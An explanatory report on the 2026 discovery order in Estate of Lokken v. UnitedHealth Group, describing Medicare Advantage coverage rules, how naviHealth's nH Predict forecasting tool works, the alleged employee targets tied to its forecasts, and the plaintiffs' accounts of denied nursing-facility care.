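# The court order for discovery into UnitedHealth's use of AI to deny claims (Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group)

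## Medicare Advantage, rehabilitation coverage and pretrial discovery

On 9 March 2026 Shannon Elkins, a federal magistrate judge in Minnesota, ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents and employees' names related to nH Predict, a program that forecasts how long a patient will need care in a nursing facility. Elkins granted part of a motion by patients and families who are suing the company and denied the rest (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order*, 2026). The order did not decide whether UnitedHealth is liable to them.

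The defendants in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, together called "UnitedHealth" here, are UnitedHealth Group, its insurance arm UnitedHealthcare, and naviHealth, which manages care after hospital stays for UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans. The plaintiffs say that the nH Predict program replaced physicians in ending coverage. UnitedHealth answers that only physicians deny coverage and that they do not rely on the program. The dispute concerns insurers' review of a patient's care while the patient is still receiving it, which is routine in American insurance.

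### How plans earn their money and why they review care

Medicare is the federal health insurance program for Americans aged 65 and over and for some younger people with disabilities. In traditional Medicare, the government pays hospitals, doctors and nursing facilities for the services they provide. In Medicare Advantage, the government pays private insurers to provide the benefits. The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, or MedPAC, advises Congress on these payments. MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) puts 2025 enrollment at about 34.9 million people, 55 percent of those eligible, and projects that the government will pay the plans $615 billion in 2026.

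Medicare pays an insurer a fixed monthly sum for each member. MedPAC's *Medicare Advantage Program Payment System* (2024, revised November 2025) explains the calculation. Medicare compares the insurer's annual bid with a benchmark that depends on traditional Medicare's spending in the member's county, then adjusts the payment for age, diagnoses and other predictors of the member's costs. An insurer that bids below the benchmark also receives between 50 and 70 percent of the difference, which it must spend on extra benefits or lower charges for members.

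This payment averages $16,242 per member in 2026, or about $1,350 a month. It does not rise when a member spends three weeks of the month in a nursing facility, so the insurer bears the cost of each additional day. MedPAC describes the arrangement as an incentive to reduce unnecessary services, but it is equally an incentive to reduce necessary ones. The payment formula does not distinguish between the two, so the people who review the care have to.

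Insurers call this review "utilization management", and the law allows it. Members accept it, along with a restricted choice of doctors, in return for a yearly limit on out-of-pocket costs and, in most plans, benefits that traditional Medicare lacks. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) argues that Congress brought private plans into Medicare partly because they were better placed to control costs in this way. It adds that the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, considers such review a proper way to prevent inappropriate care.

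Any savings from insurers' reviews of care have not made Medicare Advantage cheaper for Medicare overall, which weakens the argument from cost. MedPAC estimates that Medicare will spend 14 percent, or $76 billion, more on Medicare Advantage members in 2026 than it would have spent on the same people in traditional Medicare. Most of the excess arises because the plans attract people who cost less than Medicare's formula predicts, and because the plans record more diagnoses. Without those two effects, the plans would cost about $3 billion less than traditional coverage.

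### Medicare's test for a nursing facility stay

A Medicare Advantage plan must cover what traditional Medicare covers, apart from hospice care, so its reviewers have to apply Medicare's test for coverage. For a stay in a skilled nursing facility, a federal statute (42 U.S.C. 1395f) requires that the patient need skilled nursing or skilled rehabilitation every day, and that the care be such that "as a practical matter" only an inpatient stay in such a facility can provide it.

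Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2017), a service is "skilled" only if a physician has ordered it, it requires the training of a professional such as a registered nurse or physical therapist, and such a professional provides or supervises it. Help with washing and dressing alone does not qualify.

Guidance from the Social Security Administration (2022) counts therapy on five days a week as "daily" for a patient who is in the facility only for rehabilitation, if the facility does not offer therapy on all seven days. A break of a day or two does not necessarily end coverage.

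The practical test leaves more room for judgment. The regulation, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, gives the example of a patient for whom traveling to the nearest outpatient clinic would be an excessive physical hardship. The cost and efficiency of the alternatives also count, but whether Medicare would pay for them does not. A patient who could get daily physical therapy at a clinic cannot qualify for a nursing facility merely because they lack the part of Medicare that covers clinic visits. UnitedHealth Group gives the example of a patient who still needs skilled therapy but does not qualify because they could receive it effectively at home.

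Physicians can disagree in good faith about such cases. An 81-year-old who lives alone up a flight of stairs may or may not manage with a visiting therapist, depending on that person's strength, balance and home. None of these conditions depends on how long other patients with the same injury stayed, which is why the plaintiffs object to any use of a forecast built from other patients' records in the decision.

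Three kinds of institution matter in the case. Skilled nursing facilities take patients who need daily nursing or therapy but no longer need a hospital. Inpatient rehabilitation facilities provide intensive therapy from a multidisciplinary team under a rehabilitation physician. Long-term acute care hospitals treat patients with complex medical needs who require a long hospital stay and daily physician visits. UnitedHealth says it uses nH Predict only for skilled nursing facilities, and that claim affected how much Elkins ordered the company to produce.

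### One patient, from hospital to appeal

Ruth, an invented patient, is 81 and belongs to a UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage plan. Surgeons have repaired her broken hip, and her hospital wants to send her to a skilled nursing facility. The plan must first approve the move, a step called prior authorization. Since 1 January 2026, plans have had to answer urgent requests within 72 hours and others within seven calendar days, down from 14. They must also give a specific reason for a refusal. CMS (2024) describes the rule in its fact sheet *CMS Interoperability and Prior Authorization Final Rule*. A plan can still take 14 days in all if it obtains an extension, according to the law firm Manatt's summary, *CMS Final Rule Requires Payers to Modify Prior Authorization, Create New APIs*.

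At naviHealth, the request goes to a care coordinator, a nurse or therapist who may approve it but may not deny it. A coordinator who cannot tell whether the stay meets Medicare's test refers the case to a medical director, a physician. UnitedHealth Group reports having about 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors. This is the company's description of its own rules, and the lawsuit is about whether its staff worked that way in practice. If the medical director denied the request, Ruth would have 65 days from the date of the notice to appeal, the limit since January 2025 according to CMS's *Medicare Managed Care Appeals & Grievances*.

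Suppose that naviHealth approves. Ruth moves to the facility, and a second review, the continued-stay review, begins. The coordinator sets dates for collecting her records from the facility and, according to UnitedHealth, uses nH Predict to help choose them. On each date the coordinator either authorizes more days or passes the case to a medical director. In the third week a medical director concludes that Ruth no longer needs daily skilled care.

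On Tuesday the facility gives Ruth a Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage, which lists Thursday as the day her coverage ends. The plan made that decision, but the facility has to deliver the notice, as CMS's *FFS & MA NOMNC/DENC* explains. She must have it at least two days before coverage ends. To get a fast appeal, she has to request it by noon on the day before the end date. That day is Wednesday, so she has roughly a day from when she first saw the notice.

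Her appeal goes to a Quality Improvement Organization, an independent reviewer under contract to Medicare. An appeal made on time skips the plan's internal review, according to CMS's *Beneficiary Family Centered Care-Quality Improvement Organization (BFCC-QIO) Review*. Medicare.gov's *Fast appeals* describes the remaining steps. The reviewer notifies the facility, which must give Ruth a Detailed Explanation of Non-Coverage by the end of that day. This notice gives the reasons for ending coverage, the Medicare rule behind them and how the rule applies to her. The reviewer asks Ruth why she thinks the stay should continue, reads her medical records, and decides by close of business on the day after it has the information it needs.

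Ruth will have her answer on Thursday if the records arrive on Wednesday, but it may not come until Friday if they arrive on Thursday. If she loses, she may have to pay for Friday's care herself, and the possible bill grows the longer she stays while appealing. She can ask for a second review, which takes up to 14 days, and then go on to an administrative hearing, Medicare's appeals council and a federal court. A chart from Medicare Interactive, an information service for patients, shows no decision deadline for those last three levels.

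After a patient wins an appeal, the plan can issue a new notice, and the patient may have to appeal again. LeadingAge, an association of nursing homes and other providers of care for older people, reports that one patient had to appeal as many as nine times, with new notices arriving a day or two after each win. Since 2025, the Detailed Explanation that follows a won appeal must state what has changed in the patient's condition. LeadingAge expects this to slow the repeat notices but gives no figures on whether it has.

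The CMS (2024) fact sheet *Contract Year 2025 Medicare Advantage and Part D Final Rule* describes two other protections, which date from January 2025. A patient who misses the noon deadline can now still appeal to the independent reviewer, whereas late appeals previously went back to the plan. Medicare.gov's page for patients describes the older arrangement. A patient who leaves the facility also no longer loses the right to appeal, which matters for people who go home because they cannot risk the bill. The *Lokken* plaintiffs want to represent patients whose coverage ended as far back as November 2019, so the less generous rules applied for most of the period in dispute.

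### The path of a class action

In a class action, a few people sue on behalf of a larger group with the same complaint. *Lokken* has eight named plaintiffs, some of them the estates of patients who have died. They ask to represent everyone who bought Medicare Advantage coverage from UnitedHealth and lost benefits because of nH Predict since 14 November 2019. The group is called a "putative" class until a judge agrees that the plaintiffs may represent it.

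Such a case begins with a complaint. The defendant usually responds with a motion to dismiss, which argues that the law would give the plaintiffs no remedy even if everything they allege were true. Any claims that survive go on to discovery, in which each side must give the other relevant documents and answers. The plaintiffs then ask the judge to certify the class, chiefly by showing that its members' claims depend on common questions. Either side may seek summary judgment, a ruling without trial on the ground that the evidence leaves no real dispute about the facts. If the case survives these steps and does not settle, it goes to trial. The order of the steps varies. UnitedHealth wanted summary judgment on the named plaintiffs' claims before full discovery on the class, but Elkins refused.

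In March 2026 *Lokken* was in discovery. A February 2025 ruling had dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaces them, leaving two contract claims. These rest on UnitedHealth's statements that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions on coverage. The statements appear in its Evidence of Coverage, the document that sets out the plan's promises to members. The dispute is therefore about who or what made the decisions. UnitedHealth holds most of the evidence on that point, including the training materials, internal messages, staff evaluations and the program, while patients have their notices and medical records.

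The plaintiffs sought this material through requests for production, which are formal demands for documents, and interrogatories, which are written questions that the other side must answer under oath. The two are often used together. For example, the plaintiffs requested documents on how UnitedHealth's internal AI Review Board had examined nH Predict, and they used an interrogatory to ask who sat on the board.

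The party that receives a request can object, and the lawyers are then supposed to negotiate. UnitedHealth's lawyers describe four months of meetings and letters. If talks fail, the party that wants the material can file a motion to compel, asking a judge to override the objections and order a response. The judge considers whether the material is relevant to a claim or defense and whether its value justifies the burden of producing it. The party seeking the material must first show that it is relevant, and the party refusing must then show that it is irrelevant or that the burden is undue. Material can pass this test even if it would not be admissible at trial. The judge can also narrow a request and grant the motion in part.

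A discovery ruling like this one does not settle the main dispute. UnitedHealth objected to one question, saying it rested on the "faulty premise" that nH Predict makes coverage determinations. Elkins replied that the parties could argue that later and ordered the company to answer.

John Tunheim, the district judge, oversees the case. He made the February 2025 ruling and would ordinarily make the decisions on the class, on summary judgment and at trial. Elkins, the magistrate judge, manages the schedule and discovery disputes, and a party that objects to one of those rulings can ask Tunheim to review it. Elkins must also follow what Tunheim has already decided, because a document is relevant only if it bears on a claim he left standing. Much of the argument over the motion was therefore about how to read his ruling. Elkins gave UnitedHealth 21 days, until 30 March 2026, to produce the documents.

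## How nH Predict works and where UnitedHealth used it, 2019 to 2023

nH Predict forecasts a patient's recovery from the records of people who went through nursing facilities earlier. naviHealth has used it for UnitedHealth's members since 1 July 2019, the day it began managing post-acute care for the company's Medicare Advantage plans.

### From a questionnaire to a discharge date

The most detailed public account of the program is a naviHealth white paper for nursing facilities, *Can Value-Based Rehabilitation in Skilled Nursing be Achieved with PDPM?* (Leibensberger, 2019). It describes how the program scores what a patient can do. Someone uses the therapists' admission assessment to answer questions about the patient's mobility, daily activities and "applied cognition". The questions come from an established questionnaire, the Activity Measure for Post-Acute Care. The program has a bank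 of 269 questions, but 20 to 25 answers are enough for a reliable score.

The program needs so few answers because it uses item response theory, a statistical method that places the difficulty of tasks and the ability of patients on the same scale. An answer is most informative when the task's difficulty is close to the patient's ability, so the software chooses each question based on the earlier answers. For example, if a patient cannot stand without help, asking about climbing stairs adds almost no information.

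The next step is to find similar patients. Leibensberger lists three characteristics that naviHealth used to match records: the function score at admission, a ranking of the severity of the patient's other illnesses, and the main diagnosis, sorted into one of 17 "impairment groups". In their 2023 articles for the health news outlet STAT, Casey Ross and Bob Herman also list age and living situation.

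Ross and Herman describe a naviHealth employee entering the details of a man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease, diabetes and trouble swallowing. The employee used menus to record how much difficulty he had eating with a spoon, whether he could read and understand a newspaper, and how much help he needed to get to the toilet. Within minutes the program estimated a stay of 17 days.

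The results fill a six-page report. According to a sworn declaration by Allysia Druga, naviHealth's vice president of clinical operations, the report covers:

- how much function the patient may regain in the facility
- how long the stay may last
- how intensive the therapy should be
- the risk of a return to hospital
- the help the patient will need after discharge
- where similar patients went when they left

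naviHealth also produced a version for patients, with simple language and graphics. Colleen O'Rourke, then a naviHealth vice president, called it "very empowering" to go through the likely recovery with a patient or a daughter, as MedCity News' *How naviHealth is harnessing data to improve patient outcomes* (2018) reported. Christine Huberty, a Wisconsin lawyer who represents Medicare patients without charge, told STAT that her clients never saw the reports, and that she often found them only after filing a legal complaint. naviHealth replied that it routinely shares the findings with doctors and patients, if not the report itself.

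### A forecast that is also a target

Leibensberger calls the predicted length of stay and hours of therapy "utilization targets". According to the white paper, naviHealth derived these targets by comparing patients' actual results with a "Best Practice" set of records from the nursing facilities that performed best on efficiency and patients' recovery of function. The targets therefore reflect stays at facilities that discharge patients quickly, which may be much shorter than a typical patient's stay. Druga's declaration refers only to "similarly situated members", so it does not show whether the program still uses a selected group.

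The white paper gives results for one large health plan in the Northeast between 2014 and early 2019. Average stays fell from a high of 18.7 days, 29 percent above target, to a low of 14.1 days, 3 percent below it, which implies a target of about 14.5 days. Over the same period, returns to hospital fell by 3 percent, and the share of patients discharged to the community rose by roughly 4 to 6 percent. These are naviHealth's own figures and include no comparison group of patients whose stays it did not manage, so they cannot show how much of the change the program caused. They do suggest that shorter stays need not harm patients on average.

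Leibensberger warned that it would be "a gross misinterpretation" to treat 14.1 days as right for everyone. In the white paper, staff also adjust the expected stay as obstacles to discharge appear. Much of the later dispute is about whether naviHealth's staff could make those adjustments freely.

### What kind of AI it is, and what remains private

nH Predict is not a chatbot and does not write text. Optum, the UnitedHealth division that includes naviHealth, said in 2026 that the tool is not generative AI, according to Becker's, in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. It takes structured facts about a patient and returns numbers. UnitedHealth calls it a "data-driven care support tool", while the plaintiffs call it an AI model. Neither label says much about how the program turns matched records into a number of days. STAT describes the forecast as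 an average, but naviHealth has not published the formula, and Elkins later declined to order the release of the source code.

The size of the database is somewhat clearer. An undated product listing on AVIA Marketplace, an online directory of health technology, gives "nearly three million" patient records. MedCity News reported four million in 2018, collected since the mid-1990s, and STAT reported six million in 2023. The figures are consistent with naviHealth adding records over time, but even a large database can be a poor guide to an individual patient.

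naviHealth told STAT that the records include other Medicare Advantage members, with details of their location and "social vulnerability". It would not say more about the sources. Nor did it disclose how the patients divide by age, race, gender and income, or point to any peer-reviewed study that compared the forecasts with what happened to patients. If the company tests accuracy internally, it does not share the results. The "90 percent error rate" in the plaintiffs' complaint concerns denials overturned on appeal and does not fill this gap.

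A more basic problem with learning from past stays is that length of stay "is not some biological variable", as Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in algorithms at the University of California, Berkeley, told STAT. Patients leave when their money or insurance runs out, or when a relative can take them in. A program trained on the lengths of their stays will reproduce those pressures. If the records include patients whose insurers ended coverage early, its forecasts for later patients will be shorter too.

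Leibensberger's own argument suggests the opposite distortion. The white paper says nursing facilities had fitted therapy to Medicare's payment thresholds instead of patients' needs, and STAT notes that facilities profited for years from keeping people too long. naviHealth may have meant its choice of "Best Practice" facilities to avoid this problem, but that choice replaces one judgment about the proper length of a stay with another.

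Averages also obscure the neediest patients. Ruth Etzioni, a biostatistician at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Center in Seattle, told STAT that these patients would suffer, because conditions often change suddenly during a stay and nobody can predict this at admission. STAT quotes forecasts of 16.6 and 13.2 days, but naviHealth has offered no public evidence that it can predict stays to a tenth of a day.

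### From a $6 million purchase to UnitedHealth

naviHealth grew out of a small analytics company called SeniorMetrix. Tom Scully, who had run Medicare under President George W. Bush and helped to create Medicare Advantage, was working at a private equity firm when he came across it. "They had an algorithm," he said in a 2020 podcast that STAT quotes. "I saw it and said, 'This is it.'" Scully bought the company for $6 million, renamed it and raised another $50 million.

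He proposed to insurers that naviHealth manage their members' care for the first 60 to 90 days after a hospital stay, and that everyone share the savings. Cardinal Health paid $410 million for the company in 2015, and the private equity firm Clayton, Dubilier & Rice paid $1.3 billion for it in 2018. A UnitedHealth subsidiary bought it in May 2020, ten months after naviHealth started work on UnitedHealth's plans.

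STAT puts that last deal at $2.5 billion. InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* gives a compatible but much vaguer figure of "over $1 billion". UnitedHealth's lawyers have described naviHealth at the time of the sale as a "multi-billion-dollar company", which fits STAT's figure better. UnitedHealth renamed the business Home & Community Care in 2024, according to Becker's.

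After the purchase, naviHealth continued to work with other insurers. In 2023 it served Humana and many regional insurers as well as UnitedHealth, and their plans had more than 15 million members in total. UnitedHealth would not tell STAT how much naviHealth saves it. A 2022 paper by Optum executives reported average savings of more than 20 percent per episode of care. STAT used that figure to estimate that UnitedHealth's plans save several hundred million dollars a year.

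### The workflow in the sworn declarations

On 4 February 2026, UnitedHealth Group filed two declarations, made under penalty of perjury, on how naviHealth reviews care. One was from Druga and the other from Andrea Vogler, the physician who oversees the training of medical directors.

According to Druga, the roughly 2,000 staff who can approve care but not deny it consist of about 460 prior-authorization reviewers, who handle requests before a stay begins, and 1,500 care coordinators, who follow patients during their stays. There are about 16 of these staff for each of the 122 medical directors. These figures are for early 2026, and the staff may have been larger or smaller in the years the lawsuit covers.

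New medical directors train for eight to twelve weeks. Specialists in each type of facility teach them Medicare's criteria, and according to Vogler, the directors then review each patient's clinical information individually. Vogler's declaration does not mention nH Predict, although what medical directors learn about the program, or are told to do with it, is close to the center of the case.

According to Druga, nH Predict helps coordinators during a stay to choose review dates and prepare for discharge, for example by arranging home care or ordering safety equipment in time. The coordinator remains responsible for the review schedule and sets it using clinical judgment.

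Druga described a different process for prior authorization. From 2019, reviewers who could not establish that a patient qualified for a nursing facility ran an nH Predict report when they referred the request to a medical director, a physician who could deny it. naviHealth ended the practice in May 2023, after almost four years. Druga did not say whether the physicians read the reports or why naviHealth stopped producing them.

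STAT had already reported part of this in December 2023. One current and one former employee told Ross and Herman that naviHealth had used the algorithm to screen requests for nursing care until that summer. naviHealth responded only that it did not use the tool to make coverage decisions.

Other rules determined which requests reached a physician. Internal documents obtained by STAT required reviewers to refer most requests from permanent nursing home residents, as well as those from people with wounds or with cognitive impairment that affected their therapy. naviHealth said these cases were complex enough to need a physician, but the employees said physicians usually denied them. The rules were in force until 8 November 2023, so if Druga's account is also right, staff should have run an nH Predict report on many of these patients before May 2023.

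Druga also swore to UnitedHealth's claim that it uses nH Predict only for skilled nursing facilities, and added that the program's data come only from stays in them. The AVIA Marketplace listing, however, advertised nH Predict as a guide to a patient's first setting after hospital and as a way to reduce unnecessary admissions to inpatient rehabilitation. An old sales description is weak evidence of what UnitedHealth's reviewers did. Still, a forecast that a patient would do well in a nursing facility could affect a request for more intensive rehabilitation, even if the program holds no data on such rehabilitation.

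### Where the brief goes further than the declaration

UnitedHealth's lawyers cited Druga's paragraphs 21 and 22 for the central claim of their defense. Their wording was stronger than hers.

| Subject | Druga's declaration | The brief that cites it |
|---|---|---|
| All denials (paragraph 21) | Only medical directors make them, "based on application of the Medicare criteria" | Only medical directors make them, on an individual basis and "without relying on nH Predict" |
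| Prior authorization (paragraph 22) | Reviewers ran a report when referring a case to a medical director, from 2019 until May 2023 | Medical directors "have never relied on nH Predict" to deny care, and coordinators have not used it since May 2023 |

Other parts of the declarations support the reference to individual review, but not the statements about reliance. Druga swore that naviHealth "does not use" the program to deny care, a present-tense statement about the company's practice. She did not swear that no physician had ever relied on a report, and it is hard to see how she could have known that about every physician since 2019. The brief's summary of paragraph 22 also leaves out that reviewers ran reports on referral, the fact in that paragraph most helpful to the plaintiffs.

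The brief's claim could still be true even though the declaration it cites does not fully support it, and the lawyers may have other evidence. But the brief is only legal argument, so the claim has to be checked against the declaration offered as evidence for it.

A case from another insurer shows that a naviHealth physician could formally make the decision and still use nH Predict's forecast as a reason. Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, belonged to Security Health Plan, a Wisconsin plan that had hired naviHealth. nH Predict forecast a stay of 16.6 days, and the plan stopped paying on the 17th day. Records obtained by STAT show that a naviHealth medical director cited the forecast two days before the denial, while asserting that Walter no longer met Medicare's criteria. A judge later called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative". The denial came in June 2019,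 just before naviHealth started work for UnitedHealth, so it cannot establish what physicians did on UnitedHealth's cases.

### The 3 percent and 1 percent targets

In November 2023, STAT published details from internal documents that set goals for naviHealth's individual care coordinators, whom STAT calls case managers. The 2022 goal was to keep patients' stays within 3 percent of the length nH Predict had forecast, and the 2023 goal was less than 1 percent. The declarations do not cover how naviHealth judged its staff.

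naviHealth calculated the figure across a coordinator's patients. If the program forecast 100 days for ten patients together, they could stay 101 days in total. One patient could therefore stay much longer than forecast if others left early. The 2023 document also counted "short stays", in which patients soon returned to hospital or chose to recover at home, and these could offset some of the longer ones.

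The margin was still small. One coordinator in STAT's report had 27 patients. If each had a forecast of 15 days, the forecasts would total 405 days, and the target would allow about four extra days for the whole group. A former coordinator estimated that winning an appeal gained a patient three or four days, so one successful appeal could use up nearly all of the margin.

The Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024) repeats both targets, but it summarizes STAT's work and does not independently confirm them. In UnitedHealth's response, a naviHealth spokesperson did not deny the 1 percent target, but said it used company-wide data and was one of several performance measures. The spokesperson said supervisors would look into the reasons if coordinators missed the target, but the company would not apply it to an individual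 patient's care or judge an employee on it alone.

Former employees gave a different account. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist who worked as a coordinator in Georgia, said her supervisors held her to the 3 percent target and later to the 1 percent target. naviHealth put her on a performance plan and fired her in the spring of 2023. Lynch said the reasons were late paperwork, which she blamed on her caseload, and missed goals, including the length-of-stay goal. Her dismissal is evidence that missing the target had consequences, though it was not the only reason she was fired.

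Lynch gave her account under her own name, but most of the other employees spoke anonymously. Several said managers questioned coordinators who tried to extend stays past the forecast date, and asked whether those who did so repeatedly needed retraining. Supervisors also tracked how many of a coordinator's patients appealed. A training document included a reply for staff to use when a nurse thought it was unsafe for a patient to leave. Staff were to say that the forecast already adjusted for severity and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" naviHealth said the document was meant to draw out evidence for a longer stay.

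Several of the former employees found the program useful for understanding patients. One supported it because most people want to go home and get fewer infections there. They objected to how managers used the forecast after UnitedHealth bought the company. "It became a tool that you'd better make it happen or there's consequences," one said. The 2019 white paper shows that naviHealth was already measuring stays against targets before the purchase, so the change the employees describe is that they had less discretion to miss them.

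UnitedHealth said it was false that naviHealth "uses or incentivizes employees to use a tool to deny care". It said medical directors base adverse decisions on Medicare's criteria, not on a tool or a performance goal. The published targets in STAT's documents applied to coordinators, so the documents do not disprove the statement about medical directors. They do make the statement about incentives harder to accept, at least if refusing to extend a stay counts as part of denying care.

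### How a forecast can govern decisions it does not make

Suppose nH Predict forecasts a stay of 17 days for Ruth, the invented patient with the broken hip. Her coordinator schedules a review for day 14, which leaves time to deliver the required notice. By then Ruth can walk with a frame but cannot manage the stairs to her apartment. The coordinator could authorize another week without asking anyone, but that would put seven extra days on the coordinator's record. Referring the case to a medical director would not add any days at that point. Whatever the physician decides, the forecast has already influenced when the coordinator reviewed Ruth's stay and which option was easier for the coordinator to choose.

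Physicians can deny only the cases that coordinators refer to them, so the number of referrals affects the number of denials. For example, if coordinators refer 20 of every 100 patients and physicians end coverage for half of those, ten people lose coverage. If pressure to meet a target doubles the referrals and physicians still deny half, 20 people lose coverage, even if physicians make every denial and never look at a forecast.

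An independent physician should correct for this by refusing a smaller share of cases, since the extra patients would tend to have stronger claims to stay. Whether that happened depends on how carefully medical directors read the files. In 2021, according to internal messages seen by STAT, employees complained that physicians were ending coverage for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics, which Medicare counts as skilled care. A supervisor replied that one physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager at naviHealth told STAT that the company knew of no such complaints and trained its physicians to read all the documents in a case.

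An insurer can have a legitimate reason to plan reviews around a forecast, since it has to choose some date and a reasonable estimate spares patients and facilities needless requests for records. CMS told STAT in 2023 that a plan may use an algorithm to help predict how long a patient will stay, but may not end coverage on the prediction alone, and that a clinician must reassess the patient first. Many uses of a prediction could fall between helping with planning and effectively deciding when coverage ends.

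UnitedHealth's records could show where its practice fell in that area. The most useful evidence would be a comparison of patients in similar condition who had different forecasts, to see whether those with shorter forecasts lost coverage sooner. Finding that many stays ended near the forecast date would not be enough, because accurate forecasts would produce the same pattern. For prior authorization, the change in May 2023 also allows a comparison between denials made with the reports and denials made without them. That comparison is cleanest before November 2023, when naviHealth relaxed its other referral rules.

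## The 2023 complaint and the evidence on denials

The estates of two Wisconsin men, Gene Lokken and Dale Tetzloff, sued UnitedHealth on 14 November 2023, the day STAT published the 1 percent target for care coordinators. They did not have UnitedHealth's records and took much of their account of nH Predict from STAT's reporting. The *Class Action Complaint* (2023), filed by Karen Hanson Riebel and other lawyers, made 25 claims, 21 of which accused UnitedHealth of insurance bad faith, each under a different state's law.

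On 5 April 2024 the lawyers filed the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), with eight plaintiffs and seven claims. Lokken's estate stayed in the case, but Tetzloff's is not among the eight. The original contract claim had quoted nothing from a UnitedHealth plan. The new one quotes a passage from the Evidence of Coverage that became central to the case, in which UnitedHealth promises that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" on members' care according to whether the care is appropriate and covered.

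### The theory that staff had to follow the forecast

According to the plaintiffs, UnitedHealth used nH Predict both to refuse prior authorization and to end coverage during a stay. They allege that the company told employees not to deviate from the forecasts and disciplined or fired those who did, regardless of what the patient needed. They cite STAT for the 1 percent target and the firings. They allege the instruction not to deviate on "information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for allegations they cannot yet support with direct evidence.

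In the complaint, the plaintiffs say that UnitedHealth let patients' medical needs be "wholly determined by AI". They make a more careful claim in their *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026), arguing that employees were not free to reject nH Predict's "recommendations". This claim is easier to reconcile with UnitedHealth's rule that only physicians deny coverage, but to prove it the plaintiffs will need evidence about the physicians as well as the coordinators.

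The plaintiffs also say they are challenging UnitedHealth's failure to make genuine individual decisions, not the medical judgment in any one case. Under that theory, a denial could breach the contract even if a careful physician would have reached the same result, though the patient might struggle to show any loss.

The plaintiffs also allege that as soon as a patient wins an appeal, UnitedHealth issues a new denial. They say that when a patient gets as far as an administrative law judge, the company usually pays or does not contest the case, so that no case goes far enough to test the practice itself.

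The amended complaint turns these allegations into seven claims:

| Claim | Law | Group the plaintiffs would represent |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Nationwide | Members who lost benefits because of nH Predict |
| Breach of the duty of good faith and fair dealing | Nationwide | Members who lost benefits because of nH Predict |
| Unjust enrichment | Nationwide | Everyone who bought a plan |
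| Insurance bad faith | 21 states | Buyers in those states |
| Negligence, for violating an insurance statute | Oregon | Buyers in Oregon |
| Unfair and deceptive insurance practices | Minnesota | Everyone who bought a plan |
| Unfair competition | California | Buyers in California |

The plaintiffs seek damages, including punitive damages, and an order stopping the practice. Only the first two claims survived the February 2025 ruling.

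The broadest proposed class covers everyone who bought a Medicare Advantage plan from UnitedHealth since 14 November 2019. It includes people who never had a claim denied, on the argument that they paid for a plan with individual review and did not get one. The two surviving claims cover only members who lost benefits because of nH Predict. That group is harder to identify because it requires determining which denials the program caused.

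The plaintiffs' lawyers put the size of the class in the "thousands" in 2023 and in the "hundreds of thousands or millions" in 2024. At the time of the first filing, one of them told Reuters that the class could include tens of thousands of people and that damages could reach billions of dollars, according to McKnight's, a news outlet for the nursing home industry.

### Gene Lokken's case

The account of Lokken's care comes from his estate, and no court has yet tested it. He was 91 when he fell at home in May 2022 and broke his leg and ankle. His health declined in the hospital, and his doctor recommended hospice care. Around 11 May he entered Tomahawk Health Services, a nursing facility, as a hospice resident. He was very weak, in constant pain and not communicating.

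After a month he began to improve. On about 24 June an orthopedic doctor removed his splint, fitted a boot and cleared him to start putting weight on the leg in physical therapy. UnitedHealth paid for his care from 1 July. His therapists reported that he was slowly gaining strength and mobility but still needed intensive therapy.

UnitedHealth stopped paying on about 20 July, saying that more days in the facility were "not medically necessary". The physical therapist's notes recorded reduced movement and "Paralysis/Weakness". According to the estate, UnitedHealth had these notes but did not review them.

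Lokken and his family appealed. In a letter of about 1 August, UnitedHealth rejected the appeal because he had no acute medical problem, could feed himself and needed little help with hygiene and grooming. These facts are somewhat relevant to whether he could have managed at home, but they do not settle whether he still needed daily skilled therapy, which is the other half of Medicare's test.

The family kept appealing and paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month, or $144,000 to $168,000 over a year, to keep him in the facility, where he died on 17 July 2023. Even if the denial was wrong, UnitedHealth would not have owed all of this, because Medicare Advantage patients can typically get at most 100 days of such care. UnitedHealth had already paid for about 20 days, leaving about 80.

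The estate does not say how long a stay nH Predict forecast for Lokken, or show that anyone ran a forecast for him. The amended complaint does not give a forecast for any other plaintiff either. The dates and letters are consistent with a physician deferring to the program, but also with a physician reading the file and judging it, rightly or wrongly.

Only the original complaint describes Tetzloff's case. He had a stroke at 74, and his doctor thought he would need at least 100 days of care. UnitedHealth ended coverage after 20 days. On his second appeal, one of the company's own doctors read his records and agreed that he needed more time, but UnitedHealth ended coverage again after 40 days. When he asked why, the company told him the reason was confidential. He paid more than $70,000 over about ten months and died in October 2023.

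### The other seven plaintiffs

The table combines the plaintiffs' count of days, from their 2026 motion, with the outcomes they describe in the *First Amended Class Action Complaint*.

| Plaintiff | Days of care before denial | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Glennette Kell | About 14 | Won one appeal and lost the next; paid about $10,000 |
| Darlene Buckner | About 8 | Had a balance of about $67,000 |
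| Carol Clemens | About 10 | Lost her appeal; had a brain bleed six days after going home |
| Frank Chester Perry | About 19, 10, 12 and 14, in four episodes | Fell repeatedly; won two of five appeals |
| Jackie Martin | About 13 | Won two appeals, gave up after another notice; died four days after going home |
| Carolyn Williams | Fewer than 10 | Won one appeal; paid at least $5,565 |
| William Hull | None | UnitedHealth refused prior authorization; had a stroke four days after going home |

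Most of these counts end on the date of the notice, and coverage usually lasted a few days longer. But Buckner spent her eight days in a hospital, after complications sent her back there from a nursing facility, so that denial did not concern post-acute care. UnitedHealth had earlier refused her prior authorization for rehabilitation, and she won her appeal within a day or so. She then needed a new referral and waited several more days for a place.

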